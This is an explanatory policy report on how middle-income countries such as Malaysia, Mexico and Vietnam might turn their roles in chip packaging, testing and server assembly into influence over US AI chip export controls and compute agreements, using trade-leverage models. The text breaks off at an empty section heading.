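# How middle-income countries can turn AI hardware capability into a say over chip controls, compute access and international compute agreements

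## Where middle-income countries stand in the AI chip trade

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. In AI policy, "compute" means both the processing power of these chips and the chips and data centres that supply it. Compute governance means trying to steer AI development through rules on who may have compute and on what terms. Most of the rules with real force come from the United States, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (the Bureau) has restricted sales of advanced chips since October 2022.

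Middle-income countries, meaning those in the World Bank's lower-middle and upper-middle income groups, do a good deal of the physical work behind AI hardware. They package and test chips, put servers together and increasingly host data centres. Few of them make advanced chips, and they have had little part in writing the rules. (China was also in the upper-middle group in the World Bank's July 2025 list, but it is the main target of the controls and an AI power itself, so it is a separate case.)

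### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company that owns no chip factory, designs most AI accelerators. Akimitsu (2026), who collected market shares for each layer of the AI supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the leading firm's share of accelerators at about 86% in July 2026. Three firms sell 74% of the specialised software that engineers use to design chips.

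Nvidia sends the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92%, citing research from 2021. The share is probably somewhat lower now, because TSMC has since started production in Arizona. The foundry uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this. Five firms supply 70% of all chipmaking equipment, and five supply 90% of blank wafers.

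The processor also needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the entire market for this high-bandwidth memory, and the largest of them has about 57%. Joining the memory to the processor requires a delicate process called advanced packaging, and TSMC does about 90% of it. In ordinary packaging, which is older and simpler, workers and machines cut finished wafers into chips, enclose them and add external electrical connections. Every chip also goes through testing, and Taiwanese contractors such as ASE and King Yuan Electronics do much of this for AI chips.

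Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerators on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron lead this stage too, but many of their plants are outside Taiwan, including in Mexico. The servers go into data centres. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the market for cloud infrastructure, which is computing rented over the internet.

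To compare the steps, Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration that competition authorities rely on. Where $s_i$ is each firm's share of the market,

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly has a concentration score of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal firms and below the 1,800 threshold US agencies use for a highly concentrated market. Design software scores 2,030 (about five firms), high-bandwidth memory 4,174 (between two and three) and advanced packaging 8,100 (barely more than one). The scores are lower bounds because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of firms too small to be listed in the underlying sources.

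Testing and server assembly are two of the steps where middle-income countries do the most, but Akimitsu's table of chip-making steps has no row for either. The table below shows where eight of these countries fit in the production process.

| Country | World Bank income group, July 2025 | Main work on the path | In the US licence rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Upper-middle | Packaging and testing, centred on Penang; data centres in Johor | Named |
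| India | Lower-middle | Chip design for foreign firms; new packaging plants, including Micron's in Gujarat | Not named |
| Mexico | Upper-middle | Server assembly, including Foxconn's plants | Not named |
| Vietnam | Lower-middle | Packaging and testing, including Intel's and Amkor's plants | Not named, but in an already restricted country group in 2023 |
| Thailand | Upper-middle | Hard disks and circuit boards; data centres | Named |
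| Indonesia | Upper-middle | Data centres, notably on Batam; tin for solder | Named |
| Philippines | Lower-middle | Packaging and testing, including Texas Instruments' plants | Not named |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | Memory packaging for the home market; data centres | Named |

None of the eight countries leads any of the highly concentrated chip-making steps. Most of their work comes after the processor is made, and their packaging is mostly conventional. Foreign companies own many of the plants. A government can tax a plant, inspect it or refuse it a permit, but executives abroad usually decide what it makes and for whom.

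### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item. The Bureau decides which items need one for which destinations, and announces in advance how it will treat applications. It normally approves them under a presumption of approval, normally refuses them under a presumption of denial, and otherwise reviews them case by case. Destinations fall into lettered country groups. The most important group for chips is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

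American controls matter much more because they also cover goods that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a server builder in Mexico or Malaysia may never ship them to the United States, but two rules bring such goods under American control.

The foreign direct product rule matters more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* places a foreign-made item under US export regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. The bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* defines a direct product as the immediate product of using the technology or software. A chip made by TSMC can therefore be covered because a machine on the production line is a direct product of American technology. To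 avoid the rule, a foundry would have to replace its American tools and software, and nobody offers a full set of alternatives at the leading edge.

Once an item falls under the regulations, the exporter must work out whether it needs a licence for its destination, user and purpose. Many transactions do not need one. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, an alert from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes how the Bureau put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on its Entity List, the register of foreign parties subject to special restrictions. A foundry in any country then needed American permission to deliver chips that these companies had ordered from it.

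Under the second rule, called de minimis, a foreign-made commodity stays outside US control for most destinations if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value, according to the version reproduced by LegalFix, a website of legal texts. A $300,000 machine built in Thailand would fall outside the rule with $60,000 of controlled American parts (20%) but inside it with $90,000 (30%). The two rules work separately, so a server that passes the de minimis test can still fall under US control, and AI servers usually do, because the accelerator inside is a direct product of American technology.

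Some goods fall under US export controls if they contain any American content at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies this zero threshold to certain chipmaking equipment bound for advanced production, unless the country that first exports the equipment has put it on its own export control list. This exception is important for bargaining because a government that adopts a matching control can take over a decision that Washington would otherwise make. It is useful mainly to countries that build such equipment, which today are rich ones.

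US rules set chip thresholds in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator that went on sale in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a designer gains nothing by quoting speed at a different precision.

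The main category of controlled chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. It also includes chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. The density test stops designers from splitting one large controlled chip into several small uncontrolled ones. A lower category covers some chips from a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia's H20, designed for Chinese buyers after the Bureau tightened its thresholds in 2023, has a TPP of about 2,370. Because TPP can be added up across chips, the Bureau could later use it to set limits for whole companies and countries.

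### From one target to the whole world

The first controls, in October 2022, required licences to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment that makes them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the chip controls to three country groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5), except countries that were also in groups of close partners. Vietnam was in D:1 at the time. The Bureau promised a presumption of approval for licence applications to export to destinations outside D:5 and Macau, so the change mainly added paperwork rather than leading to refusals. Although the Bureau's stated concern remained China, this was the first time the chip rules applied to countries that nobody accused of threatening the United States.

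The 2023 rule attached controls to companies as well as places. A firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance confirming this in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had acquired high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. In 2024 the Bureau set up a fast track for data centres that agreed to security conditions. In December of that year it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, along with what it described as new foreign direct product rules for goods that help restricted countries make advanced chips.

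Then, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, imposed a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips but relaxed it to different degrees for different countries. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from particular countries, whereas this rule aimed to control large numbers of chips anywhere, on the grounds that Chinese companies were already buying through foreign subsidiaries and that a big enough cluster could train a leading model in any country.

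The rule created three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners could go on buying with little more than a certificate. Twelve were European (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), and the other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.
- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau kept the strict rules they already had.
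- Every other country got a ceiling of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

The Bureau's two stated criteria for the top tier were government measures against diversion (the movement of controlled chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them) and an industry likely to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. Every place on the top-tier list is a high-income economy. All eight countries in the table above were in the capped group. Each country in that group had the same ceiling, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as the smallest island state.

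The ceiling was flexible, which gave governments something to bargain over. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, licence applications had a presumption of approval until a country reached its allocation and were subject to a policy of denial after that. But a government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for any one buyer (about 1,700 H100s), needed no licence, although sellers had to report them.

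The largest exception to the national ceiling was for companies. A firm from a capped country could apply to become a "national validated end user", accept security conditions and build up its own stock of chips outside the ceiling. Its allowance in each country was to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s and more than six times the standard ceiling for a whole country. The Bureau calculated the allowance to keep these firms' clusters about a year behind what the most advanced models would need.

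Companies from the United States and the 18 allies had a broader status that let each place up to 7% of its computing power in any single country outside the top tier. So a capped country that wanted a lot of compute quickly would have got most of it through companies that had made their own arrangements with the Bureau. Its government would have had no role in much of this unless it had something to offer at the start.

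A licence exception covered the manufacturing work that middle-income countries already do. It let private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, and these shipments did not count towards national ceilings. The companies had to keep records of incoming and outgoing chips and could not use them to train models. A server plant in Mexico could therefore have handled any number of accelerators without Mexico gaining the use of any. The Bureau's stated aim was to avoid disrupting supply chains, and the exception did that, but it gave countries no extra allocation for manufacturing AI hardware.

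Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The reversal is weak evidence of middle-income countries' influence. Chip companies and rich allies were also protesting, and the new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's work, so it is unclear how much the capped governments contributed.

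About 18 months of uncertainty followed, during which the rule formally remained in place but nobody applied it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November 2026 the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the earlier rule, rescinding its tiers and imposing a licence requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

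Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster: the manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The second matters more because it keeps advanced chips made abroad with American technology under US jurisdiction wherever they are going, even when no licence is needed today. The Bureau can start requiring licences for another country just by adding it to the list.

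### What a country might be asking for

A government can have several kinds of influence over chip controls, compute access and compute agreements, and it can gain one kind without the others. Much of the writing on the subject is about "middle powers", meaning capable states other than the United States and China, whatever their income. The term covers Britain and France as well as Thailand and Vietnam, so the conclusions of this work may not all apply to poorer countries. Chatham House, a London research institute, concludes that complete technological independence is out of reach for most countries, but that some control and leverage is possible. It adds that even the United States and China are not self-sufficient.

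A middle-income country may want a say in export controls, which means getting another government to change its rules, for example by moving the country to a better country group, raising a threshold or exempting a kind of buyer. The country has a say if the text of a rule or its enforcement changes because of something the country did. Consultation alone is not enough, because anyone, including a foreign ministry, can comment when the US Bureau of Industry and Security invites public comments on its rules.

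In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) group access to compute with skills, local-language capability and industrial strategy as ways of securing a fair share of AI's benefits. They write that, for many governments, securing that share is more pressing than controlling AI's risks. Access varies in strength. A local university or company may own accelerators. A foreign cloud company may own them and run them in the country, perhaps for customers on another continent. Or people may use a model over the internet that runs on chips in Virginia, which the Diffusion Rule would not have restricted. Counting the chips inside a country's borders does not distinguish the first case from the second.

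Getting more chips can also conflict with gaining a say in the rules. The Diffusion Rule, for example, offered to double a government's chip allocation if it gave security assurances, which would have committed it to American terms. This may be a good trade for a country that mainly wants computing power, but it is not the same as getting the terms changed.

The third aim is a role in international agreements, including any future agreement that limits or monitors compute. Such a role could be a vote on the text, a place on a technical body, or a part in inspecting chips and data centres. Schwab and colleagues think middle powers acting alone cannot write binding treaties that constrain the leading AI laboratories, but could build the systems that make such treaties work. One precedent is the 2024 convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Eleven non-member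 states helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and none from South or Southeast Asia. Six of the eight countries in the table are in those two regions, including all those with a large chip-packaging industry.

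## How another country's dependence becomes bargaining power

A country that wants looser export rules, more chips or a place in treaty negotiations needs another government to do something it would not otherwise do. Leverage is the ability to bring this about by affecting what the other side gains or loses. Economists and political scientists have worked out in some detail how trade creates leverage, mostly by studying how large countries pressure small ones. Much of the reasoning also works in the other direction, so it can be used to estimate roughly what a packaging plant in Penang or a server factory in Mexico might be worth in a negotiation. Usually it is not worth much, but this depends heavily on how easily customers could switch suppliers, which is hard to measure.

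### Unequal dependence

The usual starting point is the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises its argument. Between the wars, Nazi Germany arranged its trade to get as much leverage as possible over its neighbours. Hirschman argued that trade could give Germany this leverage even though it was voluntary and benefited both sides, because they did not necessarily benefit equally. If ending the trade would badly hurt a small neighbour and barely affect Germany, Germany could ask for something in return for continuing it.

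A country can gain influence from any trade that its partner would struggle to replace, because it can threaten to stop that trade. Germany often paid its eastern neighbours more than the world price for their exports, and some readers attributed all of its influence to this subsidy. Hirschman agreed that subsidies could buy influence but denied that they were necessary.

Hirschman advised small trading countries to avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power, and he designed what is now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was. The index only records who trades with whom, but Hirschman had argued that a country's dependence is determined by how easily it could find other buyers and sellers. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) point out in *Economic Power in International Trade* that he and nearly everyone after him used observed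 trade flows as a stand-in for this. For chips, the difference between trade flows and dependence is large, because a country can sell a great deal of something that its customers could easily get elsewhere.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than other nodes. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, the chokepoint effect. Their two case studies are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

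Farrell and Newman add that, besides a hub, a state needs effective jurisdiction over it and suitable domestic institutions and norms. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States that jurisdiction over advanced chips made in Taiwan. Malaysia has undisputed legal authority over the packaging plants in Penang, but they are not a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense because Taiwan, Vietnam and the Philippines have packaging plants too. Malaysia would also need suitable institutions, including at least a law that lets a ministry stop a particular shipment and officials who can tell which shipment to stop.

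### How much a threat can extract

A threat has a ceiling. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, write it as a participation constraint, a condition that must hold before the target will go along with a demand:

$$V - T \ge V^{o}$$

Here $V$ is what the target earns if it keeps access to the inputs, $T$ is the cost of complying with the demand, and $V^{o}$ is the target's outside option, meaning what it would earn if it refused and lost the inputs. Rearranging gives $T \le V - V^{o}$. A company that earns $100 million a year with access and $80 million without it will accept any demand that costs it up to $20 million, but does better by refusing one that costs $25 million.

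A dominant country (the "hegemon" in this literature) gets its power to make demands from the gap between what access is worth to another country and what that country's outside option, or best alternative, is worth. It can widen the gap by making access more attractive, for example by subsidising its exports, or by making the alternatives worse, for example by requiring its customers to buy less from their own domestic suppliers. In the model, the hegemon makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and extracts the whole gap, so the target ends up no better off than if it had refused. The target therefore wants to improve its outside option.

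That is an extreme assumption, and an earlier version of the paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation*, relaxes it in an appendix. Its condition is

$$V - T \ge \mu V^{o} + (1-\mu)V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le \mu\,(V - V^{o})$$

The number $\mu$, between 0 and 1, can stand for the hegemon's bargaining strength or for the chance that the punishment works, since a buyer may be able to get the goods through a third country. If the company above has a 40% chance of getting round the ban, $\mu$ is 0.6 and the largest demand the company will accept falls from $20 million to $12 million. Doubt about whether the government will carry out its threat lowers that limit in the same way.

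High prices also use up the gap. If a packaging company already charges its customers everything its service is worth to them, they lose nothing if the service stops, and its government has nothing to bargain with. The company's profit margin and the government's political demands come out of the same $V - V^{o}$, so in this respect a supplier that sells a critical service cheaply is more useful to its government than one that charges a monopoly price.

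A country that can withhold several inputs can also threaten to withhold them together. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows that joint threats, in which defiance over one relationship leads to exclusion from many, give a hegemon more power than separate ones. One example is a threat to cut a target off from both the dollar-based financial system and semiconductors. The most useful inputs for joint threats are widely used, add a lot of value for the target and have poor substitutes. A country that contributes only conventional packaging has little to combine.

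### What it costs to lose a supplier

The size of the gap depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the quantity buyers purchase from it falls by about $\sigma$ percent relative to the other. At $\sigma = 5$ buyers switch fairly easily, while at $\sigma = 1.5$ they mostly stay with the same supplier and pay the higher price.

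Suppose a manufacturer buys an input from several suppliers whose versions differ a little. With a constant elasticity, the cost of one unit of the combined input is

$$P = \Big(\sum_i a_i\,p_i^{\,1-\sigma}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $p_i$ is each supplier's price and $a_i$ reflects how well its version suits the buyer. Supplier $i$'s share of the buyer's spending is $s_i = a_i p_i^{1-\sigma} / P^{1-\sigma}$, which is also its share of the sum in brackets. If a supplier with share $s$ disappears and the others keep their prices, the sum shrinks to $(1-s)$ of its old size, and the new cost is

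$$P' = P\,(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

Clayton and colleagues build their estimates on this result. The increase includes both higher invoices and the cost of making do with versions that fit less well.

The table shows the increase for three market shares and four elasticities.

| Share of lost supplier | $\sigma = 1.5$ | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 5$ | $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 32% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
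| 50% | 300% | 41% | 19% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 9,900% | 216% | 78% | 29% |

Losing a supplier with 13% of the market is a minor problem at $\sigma = 5$ and a serious one at $\sigma = 1.5$. The formula only works for elasticities above 1. As $\sigma$ falls towards 1, the increase grows without limit, because at $\sigma = 1$ the buyer cannot produce anything if it loses even one supplier.

These are increases in the cost of one input, and most of the inputs that middle-income countries supply are a small part of the final product. Suppose the input makes up 5% of the cost of a server and the manufacturer needs it in fixed proportions. Losing the supplier with 13% of the market then raises the cost of the server by 5% of 3.5%, or about 0.2%. With the low elasticity of 1.5, the increase is 1.6%. Losing a supplier with 90% of the market at $\sigma = 5$ adds 3.9%. The United States seems very unlikely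 to rewrite an export rule to avoid a 0.2% increase in the price of servers.

A low cost share can be misleading over short periods, though. If a $50 component is unavailable, the buyer can't use the $30,000 accelerator that needs it. The formula assumes that other suppliers can step in at their existing prices, which may not be true for months. So the right elasticity depends on how long the buyer has to adjust.

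How easily buyers can switch suppliers also depends on how narrowly the product is defined. The two sets of published estimates that Clayton and colleagues use put the elasticity of substitution for computers, electronics and optical equipment at 6.4 and 8.1. At those values, losing a supplier with 13% of the market raises costs by only 2% to 3%. But the category includes everything from phones to cameras, and a customer that has spent a year approving one plant to package one chip probably has far less freedom to switch. None of these estimates isolates AI accelerators, let alone a single step in making them, so any estimate of a packaging industry's leverage relies on a guess about the elasticity.

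### Evidence from diplomacy

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, use similar reasoning to compare country pairs. They measure country $n$'s dependence on country $i$ by taking each product's share of $n$'s total imports that comes from $i$, dividing it by how easy the product is to replace, and adding up:

$$D_{ni} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k - 1} \times \frac{\text{imports of product } k \text{ from } i}{\text{all imports of } n}$$

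The power of $i$ over $n$ is then $D_{ni} - D_{in}$, the difference between the two countries' dependence on each other. If a product with an elasticity of 5 from one supplier makes up 4% of a country's imports, it adds 0.01 to the country's dependence on that supplier. At an elasticity of 1.5, which means the product is harder to replace, it would add 0.08. Taiwan scores highly against many larger economies because it dominates semiconductors, which are hard to replace. Brazil is vulnerable to China mainly because it relies on Chinese raw minerals that it would struggle to replace, and secondarily because China's economy is larger.

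Liu and Yang compared the measure with 19 million recorded diplomatic events between 2001 and 2021. When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation, contact and negotiation between them rose by 38% on average the following year. The effect was stronger for products with low elasticities. Machinery and electrical equipment, the trade category that includes chips, was among the sectors with the most influence.

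To check that diplomacy was not driving trade, Liu and Yang predicted changes in power from countries' import patterns before 2000 and exporters' later sales to the rest of the world. They found that these predicted changes also raised engagement. This is decent evidence that dependence leads governments to engage with each other. It does not show what governments gain from engaging, because the events range from offers of economic cooperation to military threats, and Liu and Yang could not observe what would have happened without the contact.

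Their measure also relies on an approximation that suits small market shares. For a supplier with 13% of purchases and $\sigma = 5$, dividing 13% by 4 gives 3.3%, close to the exact 3.5%. For a supplier with 90%, it gives 23%, far below the exact 78%. The measure works well for ordinary trade but badly understates the power of near-monopolies, which are common at the top of the chip industry.

### Why leverage fades

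Power rises steeply as a supplier approaches full control of an input. At $\sigma = 5$, losing a supplier with 85% of the market raises the cost of the input by 61%, and losing one with 95% raises it by 111%. Clayton and colleagues put the practical difference in terms of the target's choices: facing a supplier with 95% it has almost no alternative, while at 85% it has enough of one to resist many demands. Dutch lithography is near the top of this curve, and conventional packaging in any single middle-income country is near the bottom. (The same curve gives small suppliers a reason to pool their shares.)

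A supplier loses leverage when its market share falls, but also as buyers get better at switching. In the first months after a cut-off, buyers may have only the plants they have already approved, and the effective elasticity might be 1.5. Later they approve others, redesign products or find a supplier with spare capacity, and it might rise to 5. For a supplier that had 13% of the market before the dispute, that rise would reduce the cost it can impose from 32% to 3.5%.

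Stockpiles also reduce the early part of the loss. Hirschman had a separate term, the "supply effect", for using trade to build up resources and move business towards reliable partners. An article on interest.co.nz describes the same behaviour in today's stockpiling of rare earths and the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

Russia's experience with payments shows how much a partial substitute can achieve. After the West sanctioned it for annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. According to Clayton and colleagues, this greatly reduced the financial power of the United States and its allies over Russia, and helps explain why the much larger sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. The alternatives were less efficient than the systems they replaced, but they only had to keep banks working.

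Companies do the same thing without any government telling them to. Many Western managers follow a rule called "China + 1", keeping at least one alternative to any Chinese supplier in case of trouble in China. Middle-income countries have gained factories this way, but the same customers will also want an alternative to a supplier in Malaysia in case of trouble there.

Making a threat speeds all of this up, because customers learn that they need an alternative. Clayton and colleagues find that even a hegemon can gain by committing to use less coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build substitutes and its power lasts longer. A smaller supplier has to be even more careful. Its best moment to bargain is before customers have a second source, but at that stage it is usually trying to persuade them to build plants, and a reputation for cutting off buyers would make that harder.

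### Making the threat believable

A country that carries out a threat to stop exporting also loses sales, jobs and tax revenue, and the other side may retaliate. Bhattathiripad and Veetil account for this by defining economic power as a country's capacity to harm another more than itself by withdrawing from trade. They modelled a complete break in trade between each of the 3,160 possible pairs among 80 economies, assuming that prices stay fixed and that buyers and sellers find only partial replacements for the lost trade.

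In the median pair, one country would inflict more than four times the loss it suffered, and only one pair in seven was close to balanced. The United States was in a stronger position than all 79 of its partners, and China was in a stronger position than all but one of its own. Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. Most of this imbalance comes from economic size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. Trade deficits have almost no effect on it, so the large surplus that a country like Vietnam or Mexico runs with the United States does not strengthen its position.

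No middle-income country could credibly threaten a complete break, then, but one might threaten to withhold a single input, which would do its own economy much less harm. The United States, however, would not have to limit its retaliation to a single input. The table gives Clayton and colleagues' estimates of how much profit firms in the eight countries would lose if foreign suppliers cut them off from all goods and services. The figures are for 2019 and are in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

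| Country | US suppliers only | US and allied suppliers | Chinese suppliers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 |
| Thailand | 2.5 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| Philippines | 2.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Brazil | 2.1 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Malaysia | 1.9 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| India | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Apart from Mexico, none of the eight would lose very much to the United States acting alone, and six of them would lose more to China. That changes when American allies join in. These allies include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the euro area (and so the Netherlands), which together hold most of the concentrated stages of chipmaking outside the United States. Before threatening the United States, the Malaysian or Vietnamese government has to consider whether Japan and South Korea would stay out of the dispute.

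The estimates probably understate the danger, because they count only lost supplies. Mexico's server plants and Malaysia's packaging plants also need customers, and the United States could respond with tariffs or import bans. Liu and Yang leave import bans out of their main model because they argue that, in competitive markets, a ban mostly hurts the country that imposes it. They accept that this may not hold where exporters earn more than their costs, and a new plant with large debts and a few American customers could be very exposed to a ban.

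A country can also retaliate by withholding a product unrelated to chips. Veetil (2026), in *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?*, ranked more than 3,500 foreign industries by the damage they could do by refusing to supply India. Saudi and Emirati oil and gas came first, followed by Australian coal and Chinese chemicals. Among whole countries, China posed the greatest risk, followed by the United Arab Emirates and then the United States. India could therefore probably withstand losing American supplies better than losing Chinese ones, but this economy-wide estimate does not show how losing American accelerators would affect its AI companies.

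When two countries can hurt each other by cutting off trade, they will probably strike a bargain that favors the one with less to lose. In Liu and Yang's model, they split the gains from avoiding the cut-offs equally. Suppose the target would lose 10 and the country threatening it would lose 4. The target then makes a concession worth 3, half the difference, and each side ends up 7 better off than if the cut-offs had gone ahead. If the losses were reversed, the threatening country would make the concession. Starting a negotiation also takes effort, so a country with a small advantage may gain too little from using it.

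A smaller country can still take the risk if the issue matters far more to it than to the other side. A government that regards access to compute as vital might accept a loss of 4 to inflict a loss of 2, particularly if the other side would lose only 1 by granting the concession. But the other side has to believe the government would accept that loss, and a government whose chip industry depends on foreign investors will struggle to appear willing to lose them.

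### What the models leave out

For middle-income countries, the biggest limitation of Clayton and colleagues' model is its assumption that only a hegemon can make threats. In their estimates, only the United States and China can cut off exports. The participation constraint doesn't require this, and any supplier could in principle exploit the gap between $V$ and $V^{o}$. But part of the hegemon's advantage is that it can target one company at a time. Excluding a single foreign firm costs the United States almost nothing, so the threat is credible. If Malaysia or Vietnam excluded a single foreign chip company, it might lose one of its largest employers.

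The models also treat a country's exports as something its government controls. Foreign ownership of the plants can reduce both the pressure a government can apply by stopping exports and its own loss from doing so. If Vietnam stopped Intel's plant there from shipping, it would be holding up Intel's own products, and Intel could move the work to one of its plants elsewhere. Some of the lost profit would also fall on foreign shareholders, so Vietnam would lose less than the drop in exports suggests.

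The estimates treat alliances as fixed lists of countries and assume that every American ally joins a cut-off, though in practice each would decide for itself. They also leave out reasons other than trade for complying with a demand, such as reliance on American military protection. Liu and Yang represent public anger and interest-group pressure with a random term. This is reasonable for averages across thousands of country pairs, but it doesn't help predict whether one president will back down because chip companies complain. A small cost to a well-connected company may matter more in Washington than a larger one spread across the economy.

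Hirschman later criticised his own book for overlooking an imbalance in attention. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he argued that a large country divides its attention among many partners, while a dependent country concentrates on its relationship with the large one and works harder to escape it. This might help a middle-income country that wants a small change to an obscure part of an export rule, because senior officials in Washington may not care enough to refuse.

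## Packaging chips and assembling servers

There are no published elasticities for chip packaging or server assembly, so the best evidence of their bargaining value comes from cases where a plant stopped shipping or its owner moved the work. In October 2025 China blocked exports of chips packaged in southern China by Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. Within weeks, carmakers in Asia and North America were cutting production. At about the same time, Intel moved its packaging lines from Costa Rica to Asia in less than ten months.

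### What the work involves

Conventional packaging fixes each chip to a metal frame or small circuit board, connects it with fine wires or solder, and seals it in plastic. The work uses standard machines that are generally available to buy, and contractors in many countries offer the service.

AI accelerators need far denser wiring between the processor and its memory than an ordinary circuit board can provide. Packagers usually solve this with 2.5D packaging, setting the chips side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon covered in very fine wiring. The chips first need thousands of microscopic solder bumps, which are added in a step called bumping. Intel's alternative, the Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges set into the board underneath. A packaging mistake can ruin an expensive processor and several stacks of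 memory, so customers are reluctant to try an unproven packager.

Assembling servers is heavier work than packaging chips. In Ciudad Juárez, on Mexico's border with Texas, factories assemble parts from Asia into servers and mount them in refrigerator-sized racks, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026). A rack can weigh more than two tonnes, and trucks carry it across the border. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, prices a current Nvidia accelerator at around $50,000. Nvidia's largest systems hold 72 of them, so the accelerators in one rack are worth about $3.6 million.

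A buyer that wants to change packaging plants has to qualify the new one by testing trial batches until it is satisfied that the parts are as reliable as before. Industry standards for car components include stress tests of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and trial production and the carmaker's approval add to that. CBT News, which covers the American car trade, refers to "months of testing" for alternative components. Chip designers rarely publish equivalent figures for accelerators. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, so giving the next model to a different packager may be easier than moving the current one.

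### How large the shares are

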